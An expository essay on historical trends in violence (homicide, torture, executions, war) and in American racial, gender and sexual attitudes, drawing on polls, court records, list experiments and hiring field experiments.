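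Missing cases probably make the decline in homicide look smaller than it was. In Amsterdam, reports on dead bodies survive alongside the court records, and comparing them suggests that as few as one in ten killings in the late medieval and early modern city may have brought a suspect to court. If so, homicide rates based on trials are far too low for the early centuries. Of 111 homicide cases from Huntingdonshire in 1286, 90% were definite acts of aggression, which suggests that clerks there did not inflate the count much by recording accidents as homicides.

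Better medical care biases the comparison in the opposite direction. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could save most such patients. Halving the medieval rate to allow for this would reduce the total fall from about 23-fold to about 11-fold. But most historians think medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and the average European homicide rate for that century was already more than 90% below the medieval one.

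Killings within the family fell much less than other killings. In thirteenth-century England, the homicide rate was about 22 per 100,000 people, and about 5% of victims were relatives of the killer. In the 1850s and 1860s, the rate was about 1, and relatives made up 55% of victims. Family killings fell by half, from 1.1 to 0.55, while all other killings fell from about 21 to 0.45. Medieval courts may have missed many deaths at home, but hardly enough to explain so large a difference. Much of the overall decline came from a drop in killings in fights between men over insults, often in or near taverns.

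Medieval courts were often lenient about fights over honour. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on to live a respectable life. The city gave up that category after a long political struggle between 1480 and 1530. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, courts in most of western Europe began to treat killings as crimes against public order rather than disputes for two families to settle. People were becoming less likely to commit violence in defence of honour and less willing to excuse it.

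### Torture, executions and animal baiting

From the thirteenth century, judges in much of continental Europe used torture as a regular part of criminal procedure. They generally needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to sentence someone to death. If they had strong evidence but neither of these, they could order torture to get a confession. Prussia abolished the practice in 1754, Austria in 1776, and France in two steps, in 1780 and 1788.

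Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which condemned torture as cruel and useless for finding the truth, was famous across Europe by then. The legal historian John Langbein thinks that writers like Beccaria get too much credit. By the seventeenth century, judges could send suspects to the galleys or the workhouse on weaker evidence, so they needed fewer confessions. In Langbein's view, the courts could already do without torture when the reformers attacked it.

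Governments continued to torture people after they had removed torture from the law. The French army did so in Algeria in the 1950s, as did the CIA after 2001, and both governments denied it or called it something else. In a 2017 Pew survey, 48% of Americans still said torture was acceptable in some circumstances in the fight against terrorism, while 49% said it never was.

In England the law became harsher before it became milder. Parliament raised the number of capital crimes from about 50 in 1688 to more than 200 by 1820, adding many kinds of theft and property damage, while the homicide rate fell from about 4 to about 1 per 100,000 people. By 1861 only murder, treason, violent piracy and arson in naval dockyards still carried the death penalty in peacetime civilian courts. The number of statutes exaggerates the change in practice. The historian V. A. C. Gatrell estimated that courts in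 England and Wales passed about 35,000 death sentences between 1770 and 1830, but only about 7,000 people were hanged. Jurors also sometimes valued stolen goods just below the amount that made the theft a capital crime.

Britain held its last public hanging in 1868. In the United States, about 20,000 people watched the last one in Owensboro, Kentucky, in 1936, and France last guillotined a man in public in 1939. Pity for the condemned was only one motive for moving executions indoors. Charles Dickens, for example, wrote to *The Times* in 1849 to ask for executions inside the prison because of how the crowd had behaved at a hanging. Britain hanged murderers until 1964, and France guillotined them until 1977. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, about six in ten French people still supported it.

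Far more Americans now oppose making executions a spectacle than oppose the death penalty itself. In October 2026 President Trump called off his defence secretary's plan to livestream an execution by firing squad. Catholic Standard's *Poll* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of Americans opposed the livestream, although about half of them favour capital punishment.

The 1835 ban on animal baiting covered bulls, bears, badgers and fighting cocks. The House of Commons had rejected a bill against bull-baiting in 1800, so opinion among MPs had changed within 35 years. Critics noticed that Parliament was banning the sports of the poor. Fox-hunting with hounds, a sport of the rich, remained legal in England until 2005, and cockfighting remained legal in Louisiana until 2008. These laws show a change in what people will accept as entertainment, but they are little evidence of how people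 treat animals raised for food. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after lives in close confinement.

### American opinion on the death penalty

Since 1936, pollsters have asked Americans whether they approve of executing murderers. Gallup's *Support for Death Penalty Steady at 64%* (2005) lists the results up to that year. Gallup used several wordings in the 1930s but has asked the same question since 1953: "Are you in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder?" (Gallup, 2006). In the latest poll, from October 2026, support was below 50% for the first time since 1971, according to *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026).

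| Year | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 59% | 38% |
| 1953 | 68% | 25% |
| 1966 | 42% | 47% |
| 1976 | 66% | 26% |
| 1994 | 80% | 16% |
| 2005 | 64% | 30% |
| 2026 | 49% | 45% |

Expressed as latent shifts, support fell by 0.7 SD between 1953 and 1966, rose by 1.0 SD up to 1994, and has fallen by 0.9 SD since. The net change over ninety years is only about 0.25 SD. Comparing just the first and last polls would therefore hide these swings, and comparing just those of 1966 and 1994 would suggest that the country was rapidly becoming harsher.

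Crime probably explains part of the rise in American support for the death penalty, since the murder rate doubled between the mid-1960s and 1980. The Supreme Court may explain another part. It struck down the existing death-penalty laws in June 1972, and support went from 50% that March to 57% in November. Belief that executions deter murder seems to have mattered less. It fell from 62% in 1985 to 34% in 2006, but support for the death penalty fell only from 72% to 65%. The reason supporters most often gave Gallup in 2006 was that the murderer had taken a life, or that the punishment fitted the crime.

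Murder rates cannot explain much of the fall in support for the death penalty since 2005, because they were about the same in 2024 as in 2005. Most of the fall has been among Democrats. Their support was 56% in 2005, and *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) puts it at 28% in October 2026. Republican support fell only from 77% to 73%. A gap between generations has also opened. In 2005 the firm found no significant difference by age, but the Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reports that by 2025 fewer than half of adults under 55 were in favour, compared with 52% of all adults.

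The recent fall in American support for the death penalty may be smaller than it looks. Pew's online surveys found 65% in favour in September 2019 and 66% in July 2026, while support in Gallup's telephone polls fell from 56% to 49% over about the same years. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that when Pew ran both kinds of survey in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they support the death penalty, and if that reluctance has grown, it explains part of the recent fall. Gallup's October 2026 poll also began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee had shocked many people, so support could rise again.

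### Did values change, or conditions?

People may kill less because they find violence more repugnant, or because they live under stronger states and have more to lose. Elias combined the two explanations: he argued that such conditions gradually reshape people's characters.

The growth of state power does not match the fall in homicide very well. Renaissance Italian cities had large police forces, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, but remained extremely violent. In the Low Countries, homicide fell without a strong central government. In Swedish cities, it fell after about 1630 with no matching increase in state intervention, while the Lutheran church was preaching more about sin and human dignity. Eisner suggests that people's trust in the state mattered more than its power to coerce them, and that Protestantism and a growing sense of individual responsibility may have made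 insults easier to ignore. He also admits that most such explanations were devised after the trends were known and have rarely been tested against one another. Rising wealth is also a poor explanation, because most of the fall came before industrial growth had made ordinary Europeans much richer.

Even if changing values caused the whole decline, the average person may not have changed much. Suppose that people's tendency to violence follows a bell curve, that only those beyond some extreme point kill, and that each kills one person. A fall in the homicide rate from 32 to 1.4 per 100,000 then corresponds to a shift in the whole curve of about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.6 if the medieval rate is halved to allow for victims whom modern medicine would have saved. Such estimates are unreliable when rates are this close to 0%, but a moderate shift in a whole population can nearly eliminate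 behaviour that was always rare.

### Has war declined?

Pinker's most contested claim is about what historians call the Long Peace. The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and the share of the world's population killed in battle each year has mostly been far lower than in the first half of the twentieth century. His critics reply that a few decades of relative peace could easily be luck.

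Eighty years without a giant war is weak evidence that war has become less dangerous. Suppose that ordinary wars kill 100,000 people every year, and that each year also carries a 1% chance of a giant war that kills 50 million. The long-run average is 600,000 deaths a year. But about 45% of eighty-year periods contain no giant war, and a historian writing at the end of one would find deaths from war 83% below the long-run average, although the danger had never changed. The chance of going without a giant war falls below 5% only after about 300 years. Homicide rates are better evidence of change, because no single murder makes up much of the total. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a city's killings falling from 60 in one decade to 6 in another.

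*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. A few huge wars account for so many of the deaths that Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years, for which the records are better.

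Cirillo and Taleb also object to the way Pinker divides deaths by world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people and the Second World War perhaps 73 million. Scaled to the population of 2015, those tolls become about 390 million and 230 million, which makes the rebellion look worse. The 13 million figure is very uncertain, and the real number could be ten times smaller. Still, dividing by population is reasonable for measuring how likely a person was to die in a war, though less so for judging whether humanity has become less able or willing to kill on a vast scale.

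In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the Long Peace could be due to chance by simulating histories in which the risk of war never changes. There were 19 large wars between states from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. If 24 wars were spread at random across those 181 years, the last 64 years would contain five or fewer about one time in ten. In a related 2018 article, Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

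In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often states start conflicts separately from how deadly those conflicts become. He found that states used force against each other increasingly often for most of the period from 1815 to the end of the Cold War, and that the rate then fell by about half. He also found that a war, once begun, was as likely as ever to become catastrophic.

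Pinker had discussed in his book the random timing of wars and their very unequal sizes, and he replied to Taleb that he had never ruled out another enormous war. Failing to prove a trend also doesn't prove there is none, especially with only a few dozen large wars to study. In 2020 the statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort and the political scientist Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used a method that draws on wars of all sizes, and found that wars between states had probably become less deadly after about 1950. Even if they are right, fear of nuclear weapons may explain the decline better than any change in values.

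People have announced the end of war too early before. In 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, the historian Henry Buckle wrote that the decline of war must be evident "even to the most hasty reader of European history" (quoted by Cirillo in a section of *Forecasting*, 2020). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a series that starts in 1946.

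### The historians' objections

In *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, historians criticised Pinker's use of the past. Some argued that he had relied on lurid popular accounts of medieval torture and on court records that were not compiled for statistical use. These criticisms weaken his picture of everyday medieval cruelty more than they weaken the homicide series, which rests on hundreds of local estimates from several countries and many kinds of document.

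Other contributors thought that Pinker's definition of violence was too narrow. He has responded to similar complaints by arguing that calling economic injustice violence confuses condemning something with explaining it. That response doesn't apply to the historian Caroline Elkins's chapter, which is about physical violence in the British Empire. In the 1950s, when homicide in Britain was close to its lowest recorded level, colonial courts in Kenya hanged more than 1,000 people during the Mau Mau uprising, and officials beat and tortured many others in detention camps. Statistics that cover only Europe leave out violence that Europeans committed elsewhere.

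The fall in homicide within Europe is very well supported, because it is far too large to be explained by any plausible error in estimating population or the effect of medical care. Legal records also show that European states gave up judicial torture and public executions, though officials sometimes continued the cruelty in secret or in the colonies. The evidence for a lasting decline in war is much weaker. War may have become less likely since 1945, or another giant conflict may simply not have happened yet.

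## Has racial prejudice declined, or do people no longer admit it?

Americans express far less racial prejudice than they did in the 1950s. Most of the evidence about prejudice comes from asking people, whereas historians can check the decline in killing against coroners' reports and death certificates. Prejudice has become much less respectable since pollsters first asked about it, so some Americans may have learned to keep quiet. Some psychologists also think that prejudice has survived in forms that the old questions don't measure. Researchers have tested both ideas with disguised survey questions, reaction-time tests and many thousands of fake job applications.

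### Approval of marriage between Black and white Americans

In 1958 Gallup first asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and 4% did. Approval was 87% in 2013 (Gallup, *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958*) and 94% in 2021 (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*). Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007) lists the results up to 2007.

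| Year | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% |
| 1978 | 36% | 54% |
| 1994 | 48% | 37% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% |
| 2013 | 87% | 11% |
| 2021 | 94% | – |

Gallup changed the wording of its question twice. According to its table, it asked about "white and colored people" in 1958, "whites and non-whites" from 1968 to 1978, and "blacks and whites" in later polls. "Non-whites" included Asian Americans, among others, so the middle wording may have drawn slightly more approval, but that matters little compared with a rise of 90 points. The 16-point jump between September 1994 and early 1997 is more suspicious, because the wording stayed the same. An unusually large 15% gave no opinion in 1994, and disapproval fell by only 10 points between the two polls.

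In 1968, 17% of white Americans and 56% of Black Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 93% of white adults and 96% of all other adults approved. Between 1991 and 2021, approval rose from 33% to 93% in the South and from 60% to 97% in the West. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, but only 27% of those aged 50 and over did. By 2021, approval was 98% among adults under 30 and 91% among those aged 50 and over.

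The age figures also show that cohort replacement cannot be the whole explanation. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. So approval must have risen by roughly 27 points or more among people who were already adults in 1991, whether they changed their minds or only their answers.

If opinion follows a bell curve, the rise in approval from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021 is a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations in underlying opinion. If one American were picked at random from each year, the one from 2021 would be more approving about 99 times in 100. Both percentages are near the ends of the scale, where small differences change the estimate considerably. The shift would be 3.0 standard deviations if each figure were two points nearer the middle, and 3.8 if each were two points further out.

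This shift is an extreme case. Gallup describes it as one of the largest in its history, which is largely why people cite it so often. American support for the death penalty never moved by more than about 1 SD in one direction. Opinion changed less even on another question about race. The share of Americans willing to vote for a well-qualified Black presidential candidate from their own party rose from 38% in 1958 to 96% in 2020, or about 2.1 SD. Support for same-sex marriage later rose faster, but from a higher starting point.

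Disapproval of interracial marriage also started unusually high in the United States. In a 1968 Gallup poll of 13 countries, 72% of Americans disapproved of marriage between whites and non-whites, compared with 21% of Swedes, 25% of French people and 36% of Greeks. If disapproval in Sweden had since fallen to 5%, the latent shift there would be only 0.8 SD.

### The law and the marriages themselves

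How prejudiced Americans appear in old surveys depends partly on whether they were asked about the law or about their personal approval, since people can disapprove of a marriage without wanting to make it a crime. In January 1965, when 19 states still banned marriage between Black and white people, Gallup asked about such laws. Nationally, 48% approved of them and 46% disapproved. Among white Southerners, 72% approved, compared with 42% of other white Americans. On the 1968 question about personal approval of these marriages, people who disapproved outnumbered those who approved by more than three to one.

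The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, but a few unenforceable bans stayed in state constitutions. Voters removed South Carolina's in 1998 and Alabama's in 2000, but 38% in South Carolina and 40% in Alabama voted by secret ballot to keep the ban. In 2002, 59% of Southerners told Gallup that they approved of interracial marriage, which leaves 41% who disapproved or had no opinion. Some people who don't approve of interracial marriage still wouldn't vote to ban it, so the closeness of these figures suggests that some Southerners were hiding their views from pollsters. The comparison is rough, since Alabama isn't the whole South and some people vote against any change to a constitution.

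Intermarriage has risen steadily but remains much rarer than approval of it. Livingston and Brown (2017), in *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia*, estimate that 3% of newlyweds in 1967 and 17% in 2015 had a spouse of a different race or ethnicity. Loo (2024), in *Homogamy in U.S. Marriages, 2022*, puts the share at 22.4% for 2022, using slightly different categories. These totals include marriages between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, which made up just over half of intermarriages in 2015. Part of the rise reflects the growing number of Hispanic and Asian Americans, who intermarry more often than Black or white Americans do.

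Black newlyweds are a clearer test, because Black people's share of the marriage market (all newlyweds and unmarried adults) barely changed between 1980 and 2015. Over those years, the proportion of Black newlyweds whose spouse wasn't Black rose from 5% to 18%. If Black Americans had paired off at random within the 2015 market, it would have been 84%. The actual figure is lower for many reasons besides white prejudice, including where people live, whom they meet at school and work, and whom Black people prefer to marry. Marriages between Black and white partners were still less than 1% of all American marriages in 2010.

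The General Social Survey (GSS) also asks about a close relative marrying a Black person. Livingston and Brown report that 63% of non-Black adults said they would oppose this in 1990, and 14% in 2016. The latent shift is 1.4 SD in 26 years, slightly more than the 1.2 SD by which general approval rose between 1991 and 2013. If people approved of intermarriage only for other families, opposition to it within their own should have fallen more slowly than general approval rose.

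### Symbolic racism and racial resentment

In the 1970s the psychologists David Sears and Donald Kinder observed that few white Americans still called Black people biologically inferior, but that many opposed almost every policy meant to help them. Sears and Kinder called this outlook symbolic racism and thought it combined a dislike of Black people, acquired early in life, with a belief that Black people violate traditional values such as hard work and self-reliance.

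Donald Kinder and David Sears's best-known study, from 1981, examined how white suburbanites in Los Angeles voted when Tom Bradley, a Black city councilman, ran for mayor against a white conservative in 1969 and 1973. Personal threats, such as the prospect of having a child bused to a distant school, predicted votes against Bradley poorly. Agreement with claims about Black people, such as that most of those on welfare could manage without it, predicted these votes much better.

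Kinder and the political scientist Lynn Sanders later used a related scale called racial resentment, which American election surveys have included since the 1980s. One of its four statements is that the Irish, Italians and Jews overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and that Black people should do the same without special favours. White Americans' average score hardly changed from the mid-1980s until about 2012, while approval of intermarriage roughly doubled. The average score then fell, mostly among Democrats.

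Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock objected in 1986 that such scales mix prejudice with conservative principle. Someone who thinks no group should get special favours will agree with the statement about the Irish and Italians whether or not they dislike Black people. In a 1991 survey experiment, Sniderman, Tetlock and two colleagues asked whether the government should help a laid-off worker, whose race they varied at random. Conservatives were no less willing to support government help for a Black worker than for a white one.

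Later experiments support part of this objection. The political scientists Riley Carney and Ryan Enos replaced Black people in the resentment statements with other groups, including Lithuanians and Nepalis. Conservatives gave much the same answers whichever group they read about, while liberals were more sympathetic to Black people than to the other groups. In a 2005 study by Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy, liberals who scored high on resentment opposed a college scholarship programme more when it was for Black students, but conservatives who scored high opposed it whoever benefited. Among liberals, the scale seems to measure prejudice reasonably well, while among conservatives it seems to measure mainly general views about government help.

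A more basic limitation is that nobody asked the scale's questions in the 1950s, so it can't measure change since then. White Americans might well have scored higher then than in 1986, in which case resentment would be a remnant of the older prejudice rather than a replacement for it. The flat scores after 1986 do show that these views about Black Americans barely changed while others changed a great deal.

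### List experiments

A list experiment lets people report a view without telling the interviewer that they hold it. James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens published the best-known one on race in 1997, using a national survey from 1991. Interviewers read half of the white respondents a list of three things that might anger people: a higher federal tax on petrol, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and pollution by large companies. The other half heard the same list plus a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. Both groups said only how many of the items angered them.

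The survey assigned people to the two lists at random, so both halves should have been equally angry about the first three items. Any difference between their average counts must then come from the fourth:

| White respondents | Average count, three items | Average count, four items | Estimated share angered by a Black family next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.95 | 2.37 | 42% |
| Rest of the country | 2.28 | 2.24 | about 0% |

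White Southerners seldom openly admitted feeling angry about a Black family moving in next door. By the late 1990s, only about 1% of white Americans told Gallup they would move if this happened, although people can be angry about a neighbour and still stay.

The method protects privacy but makes the estimate much less precise. If each half of the Southern sample had 150 people, and their counts had an SD of 0.8, the margin of error on the 42% would be about 18 points either way. The privacy is also incomplete, since anyone who answers "four" has admitted to every item on the list, and a careful respondent might say "three" instead. But even 24%, the low end of that range, would mean that direct questions were missing a good deal of hostility in the South.

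A single experiment cannot show a trend, and no comparable one exists for the 1950s. But we can calculate how much smaller the rise in approval of intermarriage would be if some people lied. If one in five of the people who said they approved in 2021 secretly did not, true approval would be 75% and the latent shift since 1958 would be 2.4 SD. Social pressure ran the other way in 1958, so perhaps 10% really approved then, although only 4% said so. With both corrections, the shift is still about 2.0 SD. If half of the approvers in 2021 were lying, it would be 1.7 SD even with the 1958 figure left at 4%. Lying on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the GSS figures on relatives or the growing number of intermarriages.

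### Trends in implicit bias

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and faces. In one round, a person presses one key for white faces and pleasant words, and a second key for Black faces and unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Most white Americans are faster in the first round, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as an automatic preference for white people. The result is hard to fake without practice, so it should be less sensitive than a survey to changes in what people think they ought to say.

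The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than seven million tests that American volunteers took on a public website between 2007 and 2020. The tests measured attitudes to six kinds of social group. The average automatic preference for white over Black people fell by 26%, while the preference that volunteers stated openly fell by 98%. Automatic attitudes to gay people changed more than those to race, by 65%, but automatic attitudes to age, disability and body weight changed little.

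There are good reasons to doubt that the test measures prejudice in the ordinary sense. A person may link Black faces with unpleasant words because they know the stereotypes or the history of mistreatment, without disliking anyone. Scores correlate only weakly with how people treat others. A person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.5, although this matters less for an average of millions of tests. People choose to visit the website and take the test, and they are younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, so the national trend may be different.

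Taken at face value, the result suggests that automatic associations are changing in the same direction as stated opinion, but much more slowly. *Trends and Patterns in Racial Discrimination in Hiring in America, 1974-2015* (Quillian and Hexel, 2016) cites earlier research with a similar result. The website data began in 2007, when 77% of Americans already approved of intermarriage, so they cannot show how automatic associations changed during most of the rise in approval.

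### Experiments with job applications

To measure discrimination in hiring, researchers usually send employers invented résumés of equal quality, each with a name that employers are likely to read as Black or white, such as Darnell Mosley or Ryan Walsh. They then count the callbacks, meaning invitations to an interview or requests to talk. In other experiments, trained actors with matching qualifications apply in person. Employers don't know they are being studied, so they aren't trying to impress a researcher.

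*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian and colleagues, 2017) combined all 28 available American experiments, which covered 55,842 applications. In the 24 conducted since 1989, white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. If 100 in 1,000 Black applicants heard back, so would 136 in 1,000 equally qualified white applicants. This gap had not changed in 25 years. White applicants also received 24% more callbacks than Latino applicants, with modest evidence that this gap had shrunk.

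*Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) extended the analysis to 90 experiments in six countries, with about 174,000 applications. Discrimination was flat in the United States from 1985 to 2019, and roughly flat in Britain, Canada and Germany. It fell in France, though from a very high level, and may have risen in the Netherlands. Applicants with origins in the Middle East or North Africa faced clearly more discrimination after 2000 than in the 1990s, an increase Quillian and Lee attribute mainly to the terrorist attacks of those years and the wars and politics that followed.

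More recent American experiments have found smaller gaps, but they are weak evidence of a decline. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) gives the same gap as a relative difference of 9.5%, rising to 23% at the companies that discriminated most. Quillian pointed out that large companies discriminate less than others, so the 9.5% isn't comparable with the earlier 36%.

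For *Do black lives matter to employers*, Kirk and Rovira (2022) sent applications to employers in Boston and Philadelphia from May 2019 to March 2020, then sent more in June and July 2020, soon after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Before the murder, 24.5% of white applicants and 17.9% of Black applicants got a callback, so white applicants were 37% more likely to get one. In the six weeks of protest from early June, the gap closed and then reversed. However, this later phase included only 424 applications, in two cities, during a pandemic that had disrupted the job market. According to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, the researchers thought the effect was probably short-lived.

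The experiments cover only the first stage of hiring, mostly for publicly advertised entry-level jobs. Employers may also take a name as a sign of class, or use race to guess at things the résumé leaves out, and neither kind of discrimination requires hostility. But these complications applied in 1990 as well as in 2015, so they don't explain why the gap failed to shrink.

### How much of the change do other measures match?

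The measures are easiest to compare over roughly the same years:

| Measure | Period | Change | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Black–white marriage | 1991–2013 | 48% to 87% | 1.2 SD |
| Non-Black adults opposed to a relative marrying a Black person | 1990–2016 | 63% to 14% | 1.4 SD |
| Black newlyweds who married out | 1980–2015 | 5% to 18% | 0.7 SD |
| Automatic preference for white people (website volunteers) | 2007–2020 | down 26% | – |
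| White advantage in callbacks | 1989–2015 | about 36% throughout | none |

The survey answers could be true even though the line for hiring is flat, because the two measure different things. The marriage question measures whether people find intermarriage acceptable at all. Callbacks depend on how applicants compare, so a manager with forty applications and five interview slots can turn people down over very slight preferences. On the same bell-curve assumption, callback rates of 10% for Black applicants and 13.6% for white applicants correspond to a difference of only about 0.2 SD in how employers rate them. A preference of that size could remain even if a country went from near-universal rejection of intermarriage to near-universal acceptance.

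Quillian and Lee's series of American hiring experiments also starts late, in 1985. They note that discrimination against Black workers had already fallen in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the United States outlawed it in employment. Employers' behaviour may therefore have improved early and then stalled, while stated approval of intermarriage kept rising for another fifty years.

Far fewer people now openly reject Black people as relatives or neighbours. Real attitudes to intermarriage have probably shifted by at least 2 standard deviations, even after a generous allowance for people lying in surveys. But the number of employers who call back Black American job applicants has barely changed since the late 1980s.

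## How far have views of women's roles and of sexuality moved?

Gallup first asked Americans about voting for a woman as president in 1937, two decades before it asked about a Black candidate or about interracial marriage. Long-running surveys on sexual morality start later, mostly in the 1970s, but some of the views they measure changed faster.

### Voting for a woman as president

In 1937 Gallup asked people whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were "qualified in every other respect", which implies that being a woman is a defect. HuffPost's *Americans Are Finally Comfortable With The Idea Of A Female Presidential Nominee* quotes a friendlier version from 1945, about a woman who "seemed best qualified for the job". The later version is about a "generally well-qualified" nominee of the respondent's own party who "happened to be" a woman. Gallup's *Majority of Americans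 Say More Women in Political Office Would Be Positive* lists the results up to 1999, and Rutgers' *94% of Voters Say They Would Vote for a Woman President* (2019) adds a later one.

| Year | Would vote for her | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 33% | 64% |
| 1945 | 33% | 55% |
| 1949 | 48% | 48% |
| 1955 | 52% | 44% |
| 1969 | 53% | 40% |
| 1975 | 73% | 23% |
| 1987 | 82% | 12% |
| 1999 | 92% | 7% |
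| 2019 | 94% | – |

The share of Americans willing to vote for a woman for president was still above 90% in January 2024, according to Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates*. Support hardly moved between 1955 and 1969, then rose by 20 percentage points in six years as the women's movement grew. The whole rise corresponds to a shift of about 2.0 standard deviations in the underlying attitude over 82 years. Willingness to vote for a Black candidate shifted by about as much in 62 years.

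Some of this support is probably insincere. In a list experiment from 2006, the political scientist Matthew Streb and three colleagues estimated that 26% of Americans were angry or upset at the idea of a woman as president. If all of those people would have voted against her, true support would have been 74% and the latent shift since 1937 only 1.1 SD. People can also accept a woman as president and still prefer a man. In March 1999, a few weeks after 92% had said they would vote for a woman, 42% told Gallup that a man would make the better president and 31% said a woman would.

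### Who should earn and who should keep house

Since 1977 the General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans whether everyone is much better off when the man is "the achiever outside the home" and the woman looks after the household. In the unweighted counts from the GSS *fefam* table, agreement fell from 66% in 1977 to 48% in 1985 and 35% in 1994, a latent shift of 0.8 SD in 17 years. The decline then stalled, with agreement at 41% in 2000 and 36% in 2010, before it fell to 26% in 2018. The low of 20% in 2021 may partly reflect the survey's move to the web that year. The latest figure, for 2024, is 30%.

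Attitudes stalled partly because younger cohorts no longer differed much from earlier ones. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the gap in gender attitudes between Baby Boomers and the generation that fought the Second World War was nearly as large in 1977 as the whole change from 1977 to 2016. The gaps between Boomers, Generation X and Millennials were far smaller, so the average could not move much as younger generations replaced older ones. The Council on Contemporary Families (2017) found that the setbacks after the mid-1990s were concentrated among people aged 18 to 25.

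The circumstances behind these attitudes also changed less after the 1990s. Shu and Meagher, in *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, attribute almost 78% of the variation between cohorts to changes in people's individual characteristics. For instance, the share of American women in the labour force rose from 48% in 1977 to 60% in 1999 and then levelled off. The sociologists David Cotter, Joan Hermsen and Reeve Vanneman suggested another explanation in 2011, that many Americans had come to believe in equal opportunity while also believing that children need intensive care from their mothers. That would fit survey answers from around 2000, when more than nine in ten Americans said they would vote for a woman for president but about four in ten still thought it better for the man to earn and the woman to keep house.

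### Men's right to scarce jobs

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries whether "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women". In the 1995–98 round, 38% of respondents agreed and 40% disagreed, according to pooled figures in Voxdash's *When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job*. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme put agreement at 46%, using more recent rounds from 80 countries. The two figures cover different sets of countries, so they do not show that sexism grew. The number of answer options has also varied. In 2022 respondents had five in Northern Ireland and three in the Netherlands.

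Comparing each country with its own past avoids the first problem. Menkhoff and Wrohlich's *Traditional attitudes toward gender roles are increasing among young people* (2025) finds that attitudes to women's equality in the WVS have become more egalitarian in almost every country since the 1990s, though the trend seems to be weakening among younger respondents. The level of agreement still varies greatly. Axios' *Global poll* (2020) describes wide support for gender equality around the world, but many people evidently make an exception when jobs are scarce. Most respondents in the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region would then have put men first.

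### Sex before marriage and sex between people of the same sex

Since the early 1970s the GSS has asked whether several kinds of sexual relations are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. *Trends in Public Attitudes about Sexual Morality* (Smith and Son, 2013) gives the results up to 2012. The last column shows how much more common a permissive view was among adults under 35 than among those 65 and over.

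| Sexual relations | "Always wrong" in first survey | "Always wrong" in 2012 | Latent shift | Age gap in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before marriage | 34% (1972) | 21% | 0.4 SD more accepting | 21 points |
| between two adults of the same sex | 70% (1973) | 43% | 0.7 SD more accepting | 31 points |
| between teenagers aged 14 to 16 | 66% (1986) | 66% | none | 31 points |
| with someone other than one's spouse | 69% (1973) | 81% | 0.4 SD less accepting | −1 point |

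The size of the shift in views of premarital sex depends on which answer one counts. The share of Americans who called it "not wrong at all" rose from 27% to 56%, which implies a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in the underlying attitude, twice the figure in the table. Many Americans with mild objections dropped them, while about a fifth still condemned it outright.

Behaviour had changed well before opinion. The demographer Lawrence Finer found that among American women who turned 15 between 1954 and 1963, 82% had premarital sex by age 30. Some of the people who told the GSS in 1972 that premarital sex was always wrong must have had it themselves.

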